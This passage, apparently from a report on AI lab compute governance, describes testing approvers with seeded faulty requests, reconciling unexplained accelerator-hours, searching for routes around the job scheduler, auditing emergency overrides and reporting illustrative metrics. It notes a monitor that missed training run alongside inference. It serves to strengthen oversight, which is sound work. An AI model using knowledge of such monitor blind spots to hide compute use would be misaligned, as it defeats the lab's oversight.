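The same programme should include the faulty test requests for approvers. Approvers should know that test requests exist but not which requests are tests. If approvers refuse all 20 faulty test requests in a month, their miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). After 60 refusals without a miss, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent. Some test requests should have no fault, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

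The faults should also vary, because an approver who always notices a missing end date may still overlook an unsuitable dataset. Similarly, in another of Kimpson's tests, a flawed monitor still caught ordinary training but missed training that ran alongside inference.

To test the reconciliation, the head of internal audit could authorise a 500-hour job, keep its approval out of the normal records and see whether the job appears among the unexplained hours. At $3 an hour, this would cost $1,500. A job this small is impossible to detect from the monthly total, so the test shows whether matching by chip works.

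Every three months, the lab should repeat its search for routes around the scheduler. The searchers can begin by comparing purchase and rental contracts with the scheduler's list of machines. They should then try to start a harmless program from researcher, service, agent and administrator accounts.

The monthly check should also confirm that every emergency override had its own review. The list of overrides should come from the scheduler and release software, not from the completed reviews. Reading the reviews together may reveal a pattern, such as one team using the override every time a release is late.

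### Measures to report

The values here are illustrative.

| Measure | Value for the month | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of metered compute that passed the approval check or fell below the threshold | 98% | Small dangerous jobs barely affect it, and it leaves out chips without meters |
| Accelerator-hours still unexplained | 5,000 | It falls if investigators accept weak explanations |
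| Refusal rate | 0.2% | Requests may be good, or approvers inattentive |
| Faulty trial requests refused | 27 of 30 | Easy faults raise the score |
| Median review time | 5 minutes | It hides long waits, and a short time may mean careless reading |
| Emergency overrides | 2 | Staff may be using a route that records nothing |

The refusal rate is much more informative alongside the trial results. If approvers refuse almost no real requests but catch 27 of 30 faulty trial requests, the real requests are probably good. If they catch only 10, they are probably not reading carefully. The refusal rate also leaves out requests that the requester corrected after an approver asked a question. The lab should count these separately, because approvers may do the most good there.

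Alongside median review time, the lab should also report the time within which it completes 95 percent of reviews, and how many large jobs reviewers approved in under a minute. If 60 percent of reviews take five minutes and 40 percent take two days, the median is five minutes, although many researchers wait for days.

Managers should not receive bonuses for a low number of overrides or a high coverage figure, because either bonus would give them a reason to leave things out of the records. Someone who is not evaluated on these measures should calculate them. If the lab allows it, an outside evaluator could then recalculate them from the raw records. Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, which may be enough to do this recalculation.
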